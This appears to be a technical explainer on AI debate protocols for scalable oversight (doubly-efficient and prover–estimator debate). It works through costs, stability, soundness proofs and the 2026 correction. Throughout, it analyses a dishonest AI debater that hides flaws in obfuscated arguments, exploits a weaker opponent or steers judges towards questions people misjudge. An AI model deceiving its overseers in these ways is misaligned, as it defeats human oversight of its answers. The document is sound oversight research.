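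Theorem 6.2 of the paper states the result. If M is K-Lipschitz, runs for T steps and asks questions of l bits, there is a debate protocol with completeness 3/5, soundness 2/5 and the following costs, up to constant factors:

- each honest debater runs in time K²T log T;
- the judge's procedure runs in time K² + l log T;
- people give K² answers.

The gap between 3/5 and 2/5 is narrow, but the majority result of 131 independent debates is right about 99% of the time.

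The number of answers sampled, r, has to grow with K² because the judge must tell whether a probability is off by about 1/K, and the typical error in a sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. People who carried out M themselves, without a debate, would answer at most T questions, so debate saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. In the majority vote with a 0.9 chance of "yes", K stays at 2.5 and the saving grows with the size of the vote. In a chain where every judgement must hold, K² is about T², so the debate needs far more answers than asking every question would. An almost evenly split vote falls on the boundary, because its K is proportional to √T.

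### What the proof's constants demand

The constant factors are large. The smallest natural case is a program that asks one question and returns the answer, for which K is 1. Then d = 150, and r = 192 × 22,500 × ln 100, or about 19.9 million answers. (The proof uses the natural logarithm.) The table applies the same formula to other programs. The contract check appears twice, once with one lawyer for each pair of clauses and once with a majority vote of 101 lawyers, each right with probability 0.9.

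| Program | K | Questions in the program | Answers the judge collects if Bob stops the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 1 | 1 | 20 million |
| Large majority vote, "yes" with probability 0.9 | 2.5 | One per voter | 124 million |
| Contract check, 101 lawyers per pair | About 4.5 | 4.5 million | About 400 million |
| Contract check, one lawyer per pair | About 44,850 | 44,850 | About 40 quadrillion |

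With these constants, debate saves nothing unless the majority vote has more than 124 million voters. If K were 1 in the caffeine example, the share of raters who saw a flaw would have to be within a sixth of a percentage point of Alice's 75%. An honest debater who estimates by simulation needs larger samples than the judge does, about 80 million simulated answers per question when K is 1 and M has a million steps.

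These proof constants are unoptimised, so they are a poor guide to how many raters a real debate would need. About 72 raters are enough to estimate a probability of 3/4 to within ten percentage points, 19 times out of 20. If K is 1 and every answer probability is off by ten points, a program that should output "yes" two-thirds of the time still does so 57% of the time. Better constants wouldn't remove the dependence on K², though, so a program with K = 100 would still need 10,000 times as many answers as one with K = 1.

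Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates the protocol with the 2023 figures, 150K and 192d² log 100.

The protocol in Lean is slightly simpler than the paper's. In the code that Irving posted to a forum for Lean users (*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, 2023), Bob accepts or rejects Alice's probability before the answer is drawn, and the draw uses outside randomness instead of numbers from copies of the debaters. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the checked proof covers the protocol's correctness and measures time only by counting questions to the oracle. The proof also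 requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, while the paper requires it for all inputs at once, so the Lean theorem is slightly stronger.

### Repetition and shared mistakes

The two contract checks in the table show that K depends on how the program is written as well as on the question. With one lawyer per pair, a single mistaken answer makes a sound contract fail. Using 101 lawyers per pair lowers K from about 44,850 to about 4.5, and a sound contract is then safe until each lawyer's chance of being right drops from 0.9 to about 0.7. The debaters have to predict 101 times as many answers, but people still answer only the question that Bob disputes.

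*How to Avoid Debate* recommends this kind of redundancy, either by asking several people and taking the majority or by rephrasing the question. It also requires that a small fraction of wrong answers not change the output of a computation with an unstructured oracle, which resembles requiring a small K. The paper defends this condition much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend theirs, arguing that people make mistakes, so an output that a few mistakes can reverse does not mean much.

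Redundancy helps only when most people are right about each question. If most lawyers misread a certain kind of clause, a vote among 101 of them will usually misread it too, and the debate will reproduce their mistake, because the theorem defines correctness by the answers people actually give. A dishonest debater could steer the argument towards such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this problem as future work in their conference slides, and their paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions.

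## Prover–estimator debate and the cost of estimating

Doubly-efficient debate defeats obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover–estimator debate, which returns to a tree of subclaims and follows a single path through it. In recursive debate, Bob had to pick out a false subclaim, which can be as hard as factoring a large number. In the new protocol, he only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. She can't do that if she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself.

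The main theorem of the original version contained an error. A July 2026 version corrected it, with different reward weights and a different definition of stability.

### The rounds and their rewards

The rewards depend on a number ρ that limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to errors in their subclaims. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the parent claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. The rules fix ρ and the depth d of the tree before the debate starts.

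Alice opens by answering the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability p that the right answer is "yes". A random draw then comes out "yes" with probability p. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives a small reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). Each round then has six steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's p for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
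3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers, which is a probability for each of the 2^q possible patterns of "yes" and "no".
4. A random draw from this distribution picks one pattern, and the aggregator turns the pattern into an answer for the claim, 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
5. If Alice said "too low", she receives that answer minus p, multiplied by the weight of the round. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign. "About right" earns nothing.
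6. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

After d rounds the debate reaches a leaf. Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and this time a person supplies the answer. If the leaf concerns a piece of Alice's evidence, a separate copy of Alice that has not seen the debate produces it, so she can't tailor it to the debate's path. The debate is a zero-sum game between Alice and Bob.

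The protocol checks Bob's estimates against the facts only at the leaf. Before that, step 5 just compares his p for a claim with the value implied by his own estimates for the subclaims. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the weights are as follows.

| Stage | What decides Alice's reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | Whether a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer | 1/64 |
| First split | Whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims fit his first probability | 1/16 |
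| Second split | Whether his next estimates fit his probability for the chosen subclaim | 1/4 |
| Leaf | The human's answer | 1 |

Each weight is ρ times the one before, so an honest Alice can win back late in the debate whatever she lost earlier.

The caffeine tree has two levels of three subclaims. Suppose the right answer is "yes", Alice says so, and Bob assigns it probability 0.7. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into subclaims about the literature search, the studies and the statistics, all of which must hold. Bob gives probability 0.7 to all three holding, 0.2 to a fault only in the studies and 0.1 to a fault only in the statistics. These probabilities are consistent with his original 0.7, so Alice's expected reward for this round is zero.

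Alice next claims that most of the studies show a benefit, and Bob gives this a probability of 0.8. She says this is also too low and splits the claim into the three studies. To stay consistent, Bob has to give a total probability of 0.2 to two studies failing together. Even if he spreads this evenly over the three possible pairs, each study ends up at about 0.87. Alice picks one and says 0.87 is too low, and the person who reads the study finds it sound. That earns her about 0.13 at full weight. Her expected total, which Bob loses, is about 0.14, or nine times the opening 1/64 (about 0.016) that he would have lost by giving every true claim a probability of 1.

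### A flaw that nobody can find

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can tell that the function is probably full of bugs but can't say where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

Suppose Alice submits a program in ten parts and claims that all ten work. A test of the whole program fails, and Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that exactly one part is broken, but neither can tell which. In recursive debate, Bob would have to pick a part, and he would be right one time in ten.

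In prover–estimator debate he gives her original claim a probability of 0. For the ten parts, he considers ten patterns, each with a different part broken and the other nine working, and gives each pattern a probability of 0.1. In every one of them the aggregator returns "no", which agrees with his 0, so Alice gains nothing from the split. Each part now has a probability of 0.9 of working. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the part works and loses 0.9 in the one case where it doesn't. On average that is

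0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so the average is also zero. The prover's opening "yes" earned nothing, because a draw with p = 0 never comes out "yes". An honest "no" would certainly have earned the opening reward.

Splitting again doesn't help her. If she divides the chosen part into ten blocks of code, Bob gives probability 0.9 to all ten being fine and 0.01 to each block being the only broken one. Each block then has a 0.99 probability of being fine, and her average gain is still zero.

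Bob needs the joint distribution for this. If he had treated the ten parts as independent, each working with probability 0.9, the probability of all ten working would have been 0.9^10, or about 0.35. That contradicts his estimate of 0 for the whole program, so Alice could have said "too low" and collected 0.35 times the weight of the round.

The calculation changes if Alice knows which part is broken. She picks it, says that 0.9 is too high, and gains 0.9. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to have the same heuristics, for instance because they are the same or similar models. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he wrote, we should expect some arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't defend against. The objection in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally able models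 therefore applies to this protocol too. The soundness proof addresses this objection by letting Bob consult Alice as often as he likes.

### Estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth

In the example, Bob's estimates were wrong about every part, since each part either works or doesn't. His estimates succeeded because Alice had no information that would let her exploit the errors.

A weather forecast can succeed in the same way. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. A critic who sees only the forecasts and the record of rain can't fault them. A critic who also has a barometer can, because it rains more often when the pressure is low, so the forecaster has to use a barometer too to satisfy that critic.

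Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. As *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes it, a distinguisher sees an individual drawn from a population, along with an outcome drawn from either the true probabilities or the predictor's. The predictor passes if no distinguisher in a chosen class can tell the two kinds of outcome apart, on average, by more than a small margin.

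In the debate, Bob is the predictor, and the "individual" x is the state of the debate at the start of a round, with its claim and subclaims. The outcome z is the pattern of answers to the subclaims. Bob's distribution h(x) is indistinguishable from the truth if every test f in the class satisfies

|E_truth[f(x, z, h(x))] − E_Bob[f(x, z, h(x))]| < δ.

Both averages are over the questions that might come up, with z drawn from the true answers in the first and from Bob's distribution in the second. The tests are small circuits that can query Alice, and f may take h(x) as input because Alice sees Bob's estimates before she chooses where the debate goes next.

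Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob exists by constructing him with online gradient descent, a method that corrects an estimate a little each time a new error turns up:

1. Start with a Bob who gives all 2^q patterns the same probability in every situation.
2. Look for a test that separates his estimates from the truth by at least δ.
3. If there is one, raise the probability of the patterns that this test scores too low in Bob's version and lower the others. Then adjust the numbers so that they are probabilities again.
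4. Repeat until no test in the class succeeds.

Suppose each question has a single yes-or-no claim. Alice says "yes" on half of all questions, and the true answer is "yes" on 80% of those. Bob starts with a probability of 0.5 for "yes" on every question. A test that counts how often the outcome and Alice's answer are both "yes" averages 0.40 on the truth and 0.25 on Bob's draws. Each correction raises Bob's probability wherever Alice says "yes", until it reaches about 0.8 and the test no longer distinguishes his draws from the truth. He has learned only how reliable her answer is, which is enough because the tests use no better information.

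Standard results on gradient descent limit the number of corrections to about 9 × 2^q/δ². With q = 10 subclaims and δ = 0.01, that is about 92 million.

Alice's reward in a round is itself one of these tests, since anyone can compute it by calling on Alice and running the aggregator. Replacing Bob's draw with the true answers therefore changes her expected reward by less than δ. Once the true answers are in place, the aggregator returns the right answer for the claim, and Alice's reward depends only on whether she can predict the direction in which Bob's p was wrong. Predicting that is a test of Bob's estimates from the round before, so it is worth less than δ as well. Her expected reward is less than 2δ a round, however she splits her claims. Choosing δ = η/(2d + 1) and adding the opening reward gives the soundness guarantee:

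Alice's expected reward < P[her answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly can expect a reward of at most 0.7/64 + η, while an honest Alice with stable arguments can secure 1/64 on every question. Increasing Bob's size can make η arbitrarily small.

### How large Bob has to be

Brown-Cohen and Irving sum up the result by saying that an opponent with "comparable compute" can refute dishonest arguments on average. The theorem measures Bob's computation as the size of a circuit that may call on Alice at every gate. The bound is

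O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of a claim in bits. The construction accounts for each factor. There are about 2^q/δ² corrections, and each one adjusts the probabilities of all 2^q patterns. Every adjustment means running a test, at a cost of up to qn. Writing out the whole distribution takes another factor of 2^q, and δ = η/(2d + 1) turns 1/δ² into d²/η². This is the size of the circuit that Bob needs for one round, so a debate of d rounds costs d times as much.

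The finished circuit is a list of tests, with a direction and a step size for each. When a new question arrives, Bob runs the tests and adds up the corrections without needing the true answers. Those answers are needed to write the list, however, because there is no other way to tell which tests still succeed and which way to correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their gradient descent "cannot be run", since finding the true answers takes exponential computation. The theorem therefore shows only that a suitable Bob exists for each fixed Alice, and doesn't guarantee that training will find him. In the comments on the post, Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related questions, asked whether the existence of small circuits for Bob might be too weak a result to matter in practice. The worry is fair, since the 2018 theorem also proved only that a winning strategy exists.

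The size of the circuit is a separate concern. An honest Alice earns about 1/ρ^(d+1), so the guarantee says nothing unless η is smaller than that. Otherwise a liar might earn just as much. Dividing by η² therefore adds a factor of at least ρ^(2(d+1)). For the caffeine tree, with q = 3, d = 2 and ρ = 4, the bound is at least

3 × 512 × 4 × 4,096,

or about 25 million, times the length of a claim and an unknown constant. The tree has nine leaves.

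A small tree is the worst case for the bound, because the factor 2^(3q) doesn't grow with depth. To see whether it does better on deep trees, compare it with searching the whole tree, which takes q^d steps. This is a realistic alternative. Li and colleagues point out that one can run doubly-efficient debate on the full tree, with a single question to a person, if the debaters can afford q^d steps. Both procedures have to read the claims, so the length n cancels. The factor that depends most strongly on depth can be written as

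ρ^(2(d+1)) = ρ² × (ρ²)^d.

Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by q and Bob's bound by slightly more than ρ². If ρ² is q or more, searching the tree always takes less computation than the bound allows. If ρ² is below q, the bound falls below the computation needed to search the tree once the tree is deep enough to offset the factor 2^(3q). With ρ = 4, the smallest width q for which this happens is 17.

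The table gives the figures for q = 17, with large ones rounded to powers of ten. It sets the unknown constant to 1 and η to 1/ρ^(d+1), the largest value worth considering.

| Levels d | Leaves in the tree | Bob's bound, ρ = 2 | Bob's bound, ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 289 | 10^19 | 10^21 |
| 6 | 24 million | 10^22 | 10^27 |
| 20 | 10^25 | 10^32 | 10^44 |
| 40 | 10^49 | 10^44 | 10^69 |
| 1,000 | 10^1230 | 10^625 | 10^1228 |

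With ρ = 2, the bound drops below the number of leaves when the tree has 33 levels and about 10^41 leaves. With ρ = 4, this takes about 900 levels. No computer could run either procedure on trees that large, so for these values the theorem doesn't show a saving on any tree small enough to debate.

Calling the costs "comparable" is still defensible in the usual complexity-theoretic sense, where one cost is at most a polynomial in the other. If q and ρ are fixed and the depth d grows like log n, Bob's circuit is polynomially larger than Alice's. But q^d is then also polynomial in n, so this definition doesn't distinguish the protocol from exhaustive search, and only comparing ρ² with q does.

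These figures are upper bounds on what Bob needs. Against the program with one broken part, he needed ten patterns and a little arithmetic. A trained network might reach good estimates in a similarly direct way, as people do when they look over a program and guess where its bugs are likely to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob's circuit has to be large when ρ stays constant.

Prover–estimator debate most clearly improves on recursive debate by needing fewer human answers. If Bob picks subclaims at random in recursive debate, he follows a single hidden flaw to the bottom once in q^d debates, so the developers have to run about that many before they see him catch a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that prover–estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. Each debate requires one human answer. With q = 17, ρ = 4 and d = 6, prover–estimator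 debate would need roughly 4,000 answers, compared with 24 million for recursive debate. In exchange, Bob has to do the computation needed to make his estimates.

### Could the bound be smaller?

The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to handle every pattern of answers separately. Cryptographers have studied a closely related problem, in which a simulator must produce a short string that a family of distinguishers can't distinguish from the real one. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) constructs a simulator for strings of ℓ bits that is about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the distinguishers, where ε is the margin of error. It also proves that no simulator can do much better if it uses the distinguishers only as black boxes and meets one further mild condition.

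Their lower bound suggests that a general method would still be exponential in the number of subclaims, though it doesn't cover debate, where the tests are of a particular kind. If the complexity they achieve carried over to Bob, the exponential factor for q = 17 would fall from 2^51, about two quadrillion, to 2^17, which is 131,072. The condition that ρ² be below q would remain, because it comes from dividing by the square of the error. Some earlier methods divide by a higher power. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) lists one whose complexity grows as 1/ε⁴, which would require ρ⁴ to be below q. An argument with ρ = 4 would then need at least 257 subclaims per split.

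An algorithm that Dwork and colleagues published in 2022 already achieves part of the saving. It needs one factor of 2^q where the construction of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs two, not counting the computation needed to write out the distribution. However, it adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies Alice could have. For a neural network, that logarithm is about as large as the number of weights, which may be many billions, so for narrow splits the extra factor of 2^q is the smaller of the two.

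The construction also makes Bob larger than Alice, since he calls on her many times. *Supersimulators* (2025) shows that a simulator can in principle be smaller than the distinguishers it fools. For any growth rule chosen in advance, such as "twice as large", some simulator fools every distinguisher up to that much larger than itself. The bound on the simulator's size applies the growth rule about 1/(3ε²) times, where ε is the error. For distinguishers twice the simulator's size and an error of 1/64, the bound triples 1,365 times, to about 10^651. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small Bob who reliably holds off a larger Alice, but the proof gives no reason to expect one of practical size.

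### Equilibrium and averages

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs a Bob for that strategy. This order corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium in game theory, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays a best response. If Alice had to commit to a move in rock–paper–scissors before Bob chose his, Bob could always win, but he would need a different move for each of hers. Alice is likewise the leader in prover–estimator debate because Bob's circuit consists of calls to one particular Alice, so he may have to change if she does.

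Theorem 6.2 of the paper bounds Alice's error rate at such an equilibrium. Suppose Alice's tree is stable for all but a share ε of questions, and she can answer every subclaim in it for all but a share ε. She can then secure an average reward of at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) by playing honestly. If she is wrong on a share γ of questions and Bob plays his best response, she gets at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. If γ is much larger than 2ε, she would do better to switch to honesty, so her strategy can't have been an equilibrium. After allowing for η and for players whose strategies are only approximately optimal, γ is below 5ε. With ε = 0.01, Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly.

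The proof defines "approximately" strictly. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, each player's reward must be less than 0.01/64 (about 0.00016) below the best possible, in a game where a single leaf can be worth up to 1. The proof also sets η to that value, which makes Bob's circuit 10,000 times as large as in the calculation for the caffeine tree.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked. If she can't produce stable arguments that she knows how to defend, her reward will fall below a known threshold. But the upper limit on a liar's reward assumes that Bob plays close to his best response. Against a weaker Bob, Alice might reach the threshold by exploiting his mistakes.

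Li and colleagues consider the guarantee technically much weaker than one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. They expect training to be more stable and tractable when honesty is dominant, as it is in their own later protocol.

The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In the example of the broken program, Alice gained 0.1 whenever she picked a part that worked, which happened nine times out of ten. Her rare large losses cancelled those gains over many programs, but someone watching a single debate would most likely have seen the liar come out ahead. The result of one debate is therefore weak evidence about who was right. This is acceptable in training, where rewards accumulate over many questions, but a single debate is of little use to a client who wants to know whether a particular contract is safe to sign.

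The theorem also does not restrict which questions Alice gets wrong. The 5% could include the most important ones, and the guarantee covers only the mix of questions used to define the average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues have since given a protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question separately.

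### Safety without stability

The soundness proof does not require Alice's arguments to be stable, and ρ appears in it only through the reward weights. In a delicate argument, small errors about the subclaims add up to a large error about the claim. This would hurt Bob if he matched the truth for each subclaim separately, but he matches the joint distribution of the answers, and the tests he has to pass include running the aggregator on them. The claim that all ten parts of a program work is as delicate as a claim with ten subclaims can be, since one broken part makes it false, but Bob still held Alice's average gain to zero.

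Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If Alice has no stable argument for a correct answer, she may not be rewarded for it, but she still won't be rewarded for a wrong answer. The loss of usefulness comes from the same tactic that protects Bob. When all ten parts of the program work, he can still claim that one is broken, and his estimates will again agree with one another and be off by only 0.1 for each part.

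Barnes commented on the post that the formalisation was an impressive technical achievement, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She had always regarded them as a problem of completeness, and had never claimed that soundness was impossible for a judge willing to ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano. If she is right, its value depends on how many honest arguments are stable enough to survive Bob's doubts.

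## Stability: what it means and how to compute it

If Barnes is right that obfuscation is a problem of completeness, the value of prover–estimator debate depends on which correct arguments an honest Alice can win with. She can win with stable ones. Stability is a property of a single split, meaning a claim, its q subclaims and the aggregator M that combines their answers. Write z* for the correct answers to the subclaims. Bob's estimates are a distribution over patterns of answers, and Z is a random pattern drawn from it. The split is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution,

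P[M(Z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρ · max P[Zᵢ ≠ z*ᵢ],

where the maximum is over the subclaims i. In words, if no subclaim comes out wrong with probability above ε, the claim comes out wrong with probability at most ρε. The definition doesn't restrict how the errors are correlated. Bob may scatter them, or he may claim that many subclaims fail together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in scientific meta-analyses, where researchers drop each study in turn to see how much the overall conclusion changes. Stability is stricter because it also covers errors in several studies at once.

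### Errors too small to punish

Suppose Alice makes a correct claim that rests on 99 subclaims, all of which must hold. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0. To stay consistent, he says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a probability of 98/99, which is off by only about 0.01, even though he is completely wrong about the claim.

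If the tree has one level and the rules set ρ = 4, the opening reward is 1/16, the split has weight 1/4 and the leaf has weight 1. A truthful Bob would lose 1/16, or 0.0625, because the opening draw would match Alice's answer. The lying Bob loses nothing at the opening or the split, and 1/99 at the leaf. Alice is honest in both cases, but she earns about a sixth as much against the lying Bob. Under the soundness theorem, an Alice who is right on only 16% of questions could earn as much, so her reward no longer shows that she is reliable.

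A stable argument prevents this. Suppose the claim needs only a majority of the 99 subclaims, and 66 of them hold. If Bob gives this claim a probability of 0, every pattern he considers must have at least 17 of those 66 wrong. His average error across the 66 is therefore at least 17/66, or about 0.26. Alice picks the subclaim where his error is largest and earns at least that much at the leaf, four times what Bob would have lost by telling the truth.

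### What an honest Alice can secure

The completeness theorem applies when all of Alice's splits are ρ-stable and she knows the correct answer to every subclaim. Her expected reward is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

Number the levels from d at the top of the tree to 0 at the leaf. Let e_k be Bob's error at level k, the distance between his probability for the claim under debate and the true answer, 1 or 0. Alice answers the opening question correctly. In each round, she says Bob's probability should move towards the true answer and continues with the subclaim where his error is largest.

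The opening draw matches her answer with probability 1 − e_d, so it earns her (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) on average.

At the split on level k, Alice earns money if Bob's estimates for the subclaims imply something closer to the truth than his probability for the claim. That probability was off by e_k. His largest error about a subclaim is e_(k−1), so by stability his estimates give the wrong answer for the claim with probability at most ρe_(k−1). With the weight of 1/ρ^k, her expected reward for the split is at least

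(e_k − ρe_(k−1))/ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

The amount subtracted at one level is the amount added at the next. When we add up all the splits, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

(e_d/ρ^d − e_(d−1)/ρ^(d−1)) + … + (e_1/ρ − e_0) = e_d/ρ^d − e_0.

At the leaf, a person supplies the true answer and Alice earns e_0, which cancels the last term. The splits and the leaf together therefore earn her at least e_d/ρ^d. Adding the opening reward gives

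(1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) + e_d/ρ^d = (1 + (ρ − 1)e_d)/ρ^(d+1).

This is never less than 1/ρ^(d+1), because ρ is at least 1. (The sum as printed in the July 2026 version has slips in its signs and indices, but the result stands.)

For example, let ρ = 4 and d = 2, and suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0.2, so his error is 0.8. The table shows four ways he might continue if each split lets him shrink his error by the full factor of four.

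| Bob's error on the subclaim, then the leaf | Opening | First split | Second split | Leaf | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.05 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.2, then 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 0.1, then 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| 0, then 0 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |

His loss from the lie is 0.053 whether he maintains it to the end, drops it at once or retreats from it gradually. If he had given the claim its true probability of 1, his loss would have been 1/64, or about 0.016. Each split can reduce his error by at most a factor of ρ and raises the stakes by the same factor, so he gains nothing by waiting.

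### A linear program for ρ

The definition of stability refers to every possible distribution of errors, so it looks hard to check. Li and colleagues connect stability to fractional block sensitivity, a measure from query complexity, which studies how much of an input an algorithm has to read. This measure is closely related to the number of places a randomized checker must read in a proof it doesn't trust.

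Fix the answers z to the subclaims. A sensitive block is a set B of subclaims such that reversing all the answers in B changes the aggregator's output. Give each sensitive block a weight w_B of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity at z is the largest possible total weight,

maximise Σ w_B, where for each subclaim i the blocks containing i have total weight at most 1.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed coefficients. Solving it gives the smallest ρ for which the split is stable at those answers.

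To see why, consider any distribution in which each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The aggregator errs exactly when the set of wrong subclaims is a sensitive block. For each sensitive block B, let w_B be the probability that the wrong set is B, divided by ε. The blocks containing subclaim i have total weight at most 1, because i is wrong with probability at most ε. The weights therefore satisfy the program's constraints, and their total is the aggregator's error probability divided by ε, so this ratio can't exceed the program's optimal value. Bob can reach that limit by using the optimal weights. With probability εw_B he says that the wrong set is B, and the rest of the time he says that nothing is wrong. This works if ε is small enough for the probabilities εw_B to add up to at most 1.

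Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here it gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ of zero or more:

minimise Σ tᵢ, where the subclaims in each sensitive block have total weight at least 1.

A checker can use the weights to choose which subclaims to spot-check. If the checker picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, any set of errors that reverses the conclusion has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing the subclaim picked. When ρ is small, such errors must be widespread enough that a few checks will probably find one.

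We can compute ρ by hand for the majority vote over three studies in the caffeine tree. If all three studies show a benefit, reversing any two changes the result. In the first program, each of the three pairs gets weight ½. Each study belongs to two pairs, so its constraint holds with equality, and the total is 1.5. In the dual, each study gets weight ½, so every pair has weight 1 and the total is also 1.5. Since the two totals match, ρ is 1.5.

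The number of blocks can grow like 2^q as subclaims are added, so solving the program directly soon becomes impractical for an arbitrary aggregator. Common aggregators are symmetric enough that a formula can be used instead.

### Votes and conjunctions

Suppose a claim holds if at least k of its q subclaims hold, and m of them do, with m at least k. To reverse the conclusion, an error pattern has to make at least m − k + 1 of the m true subclaims come out false. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong ones is at most mε. A count that averages mε can reach m − k + 1 with probability at most mε/(m − k + 1). Bob can achieve this by saying that a random group of exactly m − k + 1 true subclaims fails together, so

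ρ = m/(m − k + 1).

If the claim is false because m is below k, the errors have to turn k − m of the q − m false subclaims into true ones. The same reasoning gives ρ = (q − m)/(k − m).

| Aggregator for 99 subclaims | True subclaims | Errors needed to reverse the answer | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most must hold | 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| Most must hold | 66 | 17 | 3.88 |
| Most must hold | 51 | 2 | 25.5 |
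| Most must hold | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All must hold | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| All must hold | 98 or fewer | Every false subclaim | 1 |

For a vote with a two-thirds majority, Li and colleagues give ρ = 4, the limit as the number of studies grows. In a sensitivity analysis, dropping any one study doesn't change the result of a 51 to 48 vote, but its ρ is still 25.5. ρ depends on the winning margin relative to the number of studies on the winning side.

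The last two rows describe the same aggregator with different answers. ρ is 99 for defending a conjunction of 99 true claims and 1 for refuting a conjunction. Suppose Alice correctly says "no" because subclaim 40 is false. The conjunction holds only if subclaim 40 does, so if Bob gives the conjunction a probability of 0.8, he must give subclaim 40 at least 0.8. Alice can then point to subclaim 40, where his error is at least as large. In the contract check, ρ is 44,850 for the claim that no two clauses conflict and 1 for the claim that some pair does.

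A low ρ doesn't help Alice if she doesn't know which subclaim is false. To refute the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, she could split the range of possible factors into intervals and point to one that contains a factor. That split has ρ = 1, but she can't find the interval. She needs an argument from the primality test instead, even though its steps form a conjunction.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

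The version of the paper that Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted on 16 June 2025 had different rules and a different notion of stability. Bob gave his estimates one at a time. Before each, he saw the random draws for the earlier subclaims, so every estimate was a conditional probability. When Alice picked a subclaim, the next round started from that conditional probability.

These rules break down on the program with one broken part in ten, where Bob has to treat each part as equally likely to be the broken one. The draws for the first nine parts include the broken one 90% of the time, and then his conditional probability that part ten works is 1. The other 10% of the time it is 0. The draws are only random numbers and reveal nothing about the program, so part ten really works with probability 0.9 in both cases. Alice picks part ten, says "too high" when Bob's figure is 1 and "too low" when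 it is 0, and earns on average

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Bob could avoid this loss by treating the parts as independent, but his estimates would then imply a probability of 0.35 for the whole program. That contradicts his original estimate of 0 unless he raises it, which gives Alice part of the opening reward. According to the 2025 theorem, he could push the reward of an Alice who is always wrong as close to zero as he liked, but here he can't. The proof replaced Bob's draws with the true answers to calculate Alice's gain, but her next move could depend on those draws through the conditional probability.

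In the July 2026 version, the next round starts from Bob's marginal probability for the subclaim, which ignores the draws. For part ten, this probability is 0.9 in every case, and Alice's average gain falls to zero.

This correction also required a new definition of stability. Under the 2025 definition, a split was (ε, ρ)-stable if the aggregator's output probability changed by less than ρε whenever all the conditional probabilities, given any possible sequence of earlier draws, were within ε of the truth. This condition kept errors from clustering, because an error on one subclaim could not make an error on the next much more likely. Errors can cluster when only the marginal probabilities have to be close to the truth.

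The difference is large for the vote with 66 true subclaims out of 99. Suppose Bob is off by 0.1 on each. Under the 2025 definition, the worst he can do is make the 66 fail independently, and the chance that 17 or more fail, which is enough to flip the vote, is about one in 5,000. Under the new definition, he can say that a random group of 17 fails together with probability 0.388, which flips the vote with that same probability while each of the 66 still fails with probability only 0.1.

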